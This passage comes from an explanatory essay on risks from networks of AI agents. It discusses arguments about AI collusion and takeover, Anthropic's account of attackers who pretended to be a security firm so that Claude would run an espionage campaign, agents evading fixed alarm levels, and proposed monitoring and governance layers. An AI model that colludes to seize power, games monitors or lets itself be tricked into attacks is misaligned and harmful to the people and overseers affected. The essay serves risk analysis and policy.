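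The difference matters because allies with different goals have to divide what they win. In the earlier example, if five such AIs split the takeover's value of 100 equally, each would get 20. Ordinary work is worth 60, so they would do better with that even if the takeover were certain to succeed. If five copies all wanted the same result, they wouldn't have to divide it, and success would be worth the full 100 to each of them.

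A common reply to Drexler is that AIs far more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, perhaps by predicting one another's reasoning instead of exchanging messages. Making them rivals might not prevent this. If two AIs would otherwise both be shut down, each would prefer to help overthrow humanity and then toss a coin for control. Suppose that chance of control is worth 50 to each. If an AI could instead report the scheme and continue work it values at 60, it would do better to report it.

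Drexler responds that an AI clever enough to infer that potential allies exist could also infer that there are judges and competitors unlike itself, and conclude that deception is too risky. He also complains that people who consider collusion inevitable rarely state their assumptions. His argument does show that collusion isn't inevitable, but the protection comes from differences between the systems and limits on their communication, and a thousand copies with a shared database would have neither.

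### Misuse needs only a human goal

An AI doesn't need a goal of its own to be dangerous if a person supplies one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

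People chose the targets and approved the major steps. Anthropic estimates that they made four to six decisions per campaign. AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers' software divided each operation into small technical tasks, tracked progress and passed the results on. The attackers also told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. Each task looked reasonable by itself, and their real purpose was hidden from Claude.

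Shared control and memory were therefore important, but the attackers could supply much of both with a scaffold. They also relied mostly on standard security tools rather than developing new ones. If an operation takes 100 hours of work and people do 10 to 20 of those hours, the same staff can run five to ten operations in the time one used to take. The actual saving was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check Claude's findings, some of which were exaggerated or invented.

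A general model made this easier because one product could do many different tasks. But the attackers' use of a single product also helped Anthropic uncover the operation, because the company could connect activity across accounts. If attackers divided the tasks among five vendors, each vendor would see only part of the pattern. A loosely coupled system could therefore be harder to police, even if it were less convenient to use.

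Anthropic could see only the use of its own model, so its account doesn't establish how common such operations are. More have occurred since. According to the news site CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and finds that state-sponsored hackers have lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. Training models to have better goals helps prevent such misuse only if the models can recognise what a task is for.

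### Accidents at machine speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators traced the start of this *flash crash* to an investment firm that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. The firm's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

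High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and began trading them back and forth. This increased the volume of trading, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. Meanwhile, some individual shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the firm's program caused. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to it.

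None of these programs was meant to cause a crash. Each had a limited task, and they had different owners and no common memory. Reacting to the same prices and trading volumes was enough to connect them.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and *tight coupling* means that each event quickly leads to the next, with no slack and little time to intervene. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a cancelled lecture can take place next week, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

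"Tight" here refers to speed and dependence, not shared goals. The stock market was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, even though its programs were loosely coupled in their training, memory, control and goals. Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic, because organisations such as aircraft carriers run complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. But they rely on constant training and on several people checking the same thing, which is difficult when events take milliseconds.

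Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), classify failures among AI agents by the agents' incentives. Agents that want the same thing can fail to coordinate, agents that want different things can come into conflict, and agents that people need to compete can collude. The paper adds seven factors that make trouble more likely:

- agents lack information that others have;
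- problems spread through the network;
- competition favours harmful behaviour;
- feedback makes the system unstable;
- agents can't make promises that others can rely on;
- the group develops goals or abilities that its members lack;
- connections between agents create new security weaknesses.

The flash crash mainly involved unstable feedback. Only the factor about group goals and abilities resembles a unified agent, so someone who looked only for agents with dangerous aims would miss most of the listed factors.

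More integration could even have helped in the 2010 flash crash. A single agent running all the high-speed programs might have noticed that it was mostly trading with itself. Separately controlled agents with shared training could make a crash worse, because similar models might all sell in response to the same event.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control over decades, without an attack or a crash. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen if people use AI to pursue things that are easy to measure. A city might want less crime but train its AI to reduce reported crime, which the AI could do by discouraging people from reporting crimes. At first, people notice and correct such problems. But as AI takes over more of the reasoning in government and business, the corrections also rely on measurements,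 and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they want.

No AI in this story needs to seek power. Christiano describes another path, in which training accidentally produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them. A war or natural disaster could then make many of them fail at the same time. This path requires AI systems with lasting goals, but they don't have to form a single agent.

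Andrew Critch puts more emphasis on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies replace their managers with AI because any company that keeps human managers falls behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in what Critch calls a production web, and become too complex for regulators to understand. They eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Making one company more careful wouldn't change this, because less careful ones would take its business.

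How fast this happens depends on how much caution slows a company's growth. Suppose cautious companies make up half the economy and grow by 8% a year, while the rest grow by 10%. The cautious companies' share would fall to 29% in 50 years. If AI raised these growth rates to 30% and 50%, their share would fall to 19% in ten years.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares the problem to a hundred fishing boats that hear there are whales in the area. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that well-behaved agents also need an environment that doesn't punish good behaviour.

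*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond companies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI can do all of this, that dependence ends, even if every AI does what its user asks. The effects could reinforce one another. Companies without human workers could lobby for laws that suit them, while governments that taxed those companies instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters.

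Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since some governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens little say. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work.

A more fundamental objection is that people would still own the companies. Christiano, replying to Critch, doubted that competition alone would make people lose control. An AI that served its owners well could compete as hard as any other and then give them the proceeds. On this view, people would lose control only if their AIs also failed to serve them. Owners could also ask their AIs where events were heading and agree to change course. But many people own very little, and although the fishing captains all understood the problem, none of them could solve it alone.

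These accounts describe a mechanism but offer no way to estimate how likely it is. The mechanism doesn't require AI systems to have goals or to share training, memory or control. Drexler makes a related point about the world economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology as if it were trying to. He calls such tendencies *tropisms*, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. Critch's outcome doesn't require a will either. A single agent in charge of the whole economy would have no competitors, so integration might prevent this danger, but people would then depend entirely on that agent's goals.

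### Does less agency mean less risk?

Ngo and Wei Dai argued about this in the comments on *AGIs as collectives*. Ngo had suggested that a collective of AIs would probably be less agentic than an equally intelligent single AI, because its members might pursue different goals. He also saw ways a collective could be more dangerous. Competition between members might push the group towards harmful behaviour, and the group might be harder to retrain because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a shared result.

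Dai asked Ngo what he meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for AI risk assume certain properties, such as agency and unbounded goals. He said that weakening those properties makes the arguments less applicable, so it should reduce the risk, all else being equal.

Dai replied that AI could go wrong in many ways and that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe. He thought that perhaps only a few designs are both feasible and safe, and that those might be highly agentic. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who worried only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere and considered every other bomb safe. Ngo thought most of Dai's other arguments hadn't received enough scrutiny to deserve much confidence. He argued that anyone who predicts a disaster worse than any before it has to provide correspondingly strong support. Dai considered the prediction less bold, since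 the damage civilisation can do to itself has tended to grow with its power.

Ngo is right about takeover, which depends on lasting goals. His caution about untested arguments also applies to the stories of gradual loss. But the flash crash and the espionage campaign have already happened, and neither required an AI with goals of its own. Making AI less agentic would therefore reduce the danger of takeover, but not necessarily the total danger. It could even increase the total if people felt safe enough to connect many more systems.

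### Noticing and governing a patchwork AGI

A patchwork AGI would have no single product to test, so Tomašev and colleagues would watch the network for stable clusters of agents. They would worry more about a cluster if its problem-solving suddenly improved while it gathered resources and coordinated more closely.

Such clusters would be difficult to trace because people and other agents can copy, delete or replace their members. Investigators would also need records from many companies, which may not want to share them. A successful automated delivery business could look much the same, with stable partnerships, growing resources and steadily better results.

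Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- Market design: agents trade in a marketplace with controlled connections to the outside world. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and loses a deposit if it misbehaves. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it becomes abnormal.
- Agent safety: each agent has to resist manipulation and let authorised people stop it, along with any work it has passed to others.
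- Monitoring: people and software look for collusion, concentrated power and jumps in ability, while testers attack the marketplace to find its weaknesses.
- Regulation: laws assign liability, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and countries agree on common standards.

The four layers protect well only if they fail independently, which is unlikely if copies of one model act as market judges, monitors and testers.

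Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. The marketplace is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and harm could spread through each connection. People are supposed to approve important actions, but there may be far too many to review. If agents proposed a million a day and one person could check 200 a day, the marketplace would need 5,000 reviewers. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so unsafe ones may win customers. Agents could learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some levels secret and change them. Whoever runs the central controls could abuse them, and a powerful group of agents might take control of them.

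The proposal also depends on agents being in the marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork AGI that nobody planned, but agents already use email, websites and company databases directly. A network that formed through those channels would bypass the first layer, even if nobody intended to avoid it.

Rules for single models would cover such a network only partly. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If a network consisted of 10,000 specialist models that each took 10²² operations to train, their combined training would have used ten times the threshold, but each model would be at a thousandth of it. The European Commission can also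 designate smaller models, based on factors such as their number of users, but it has to assess each model separately.

Many agents run on large models that the Act already covers, which narrows this gap. The developers of these models can test teams of their own agents, as Anthropic does. But they can't test every network that other companies might build from those agents, and models that are safe individually can still behave badly as a team.

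The Act also regulates AI systems according to their purpose. If a company builds a team of 20 models to screen job applicants, the rules on hiring can apply to the whole team. A network that forms as agents buy services from one another has no single provider or intended purpose, so it is unclear who would have to comply. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single legal person. But a firm has a registered name, directors and assets. Regulators would have to decide which agents belonged to a network before they could hold it responsible.

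### What each danger requires

| Danger | Shared training | Shared memory | Shared control | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one AI system | Not needed | Needed for a long plan | Needed | Needed, and they must last |
| Takeover by several AIs together | Makes it easier | Messages or accurate predictions may be enough | Not needed | Compatible goals are enough |
| Separate AIs seizing power independently | Makes it more likely | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but each AI needs lasting goals |
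| Misuse | Not needed | The user's scaffold can supply it | The user or scaffold can supply it | The user's goal is enough |
| Fast accidents | Can make agents react alike | Not needed | Not needed, and may help prevent them | Not needed |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, and may reduce competition | Not needed |
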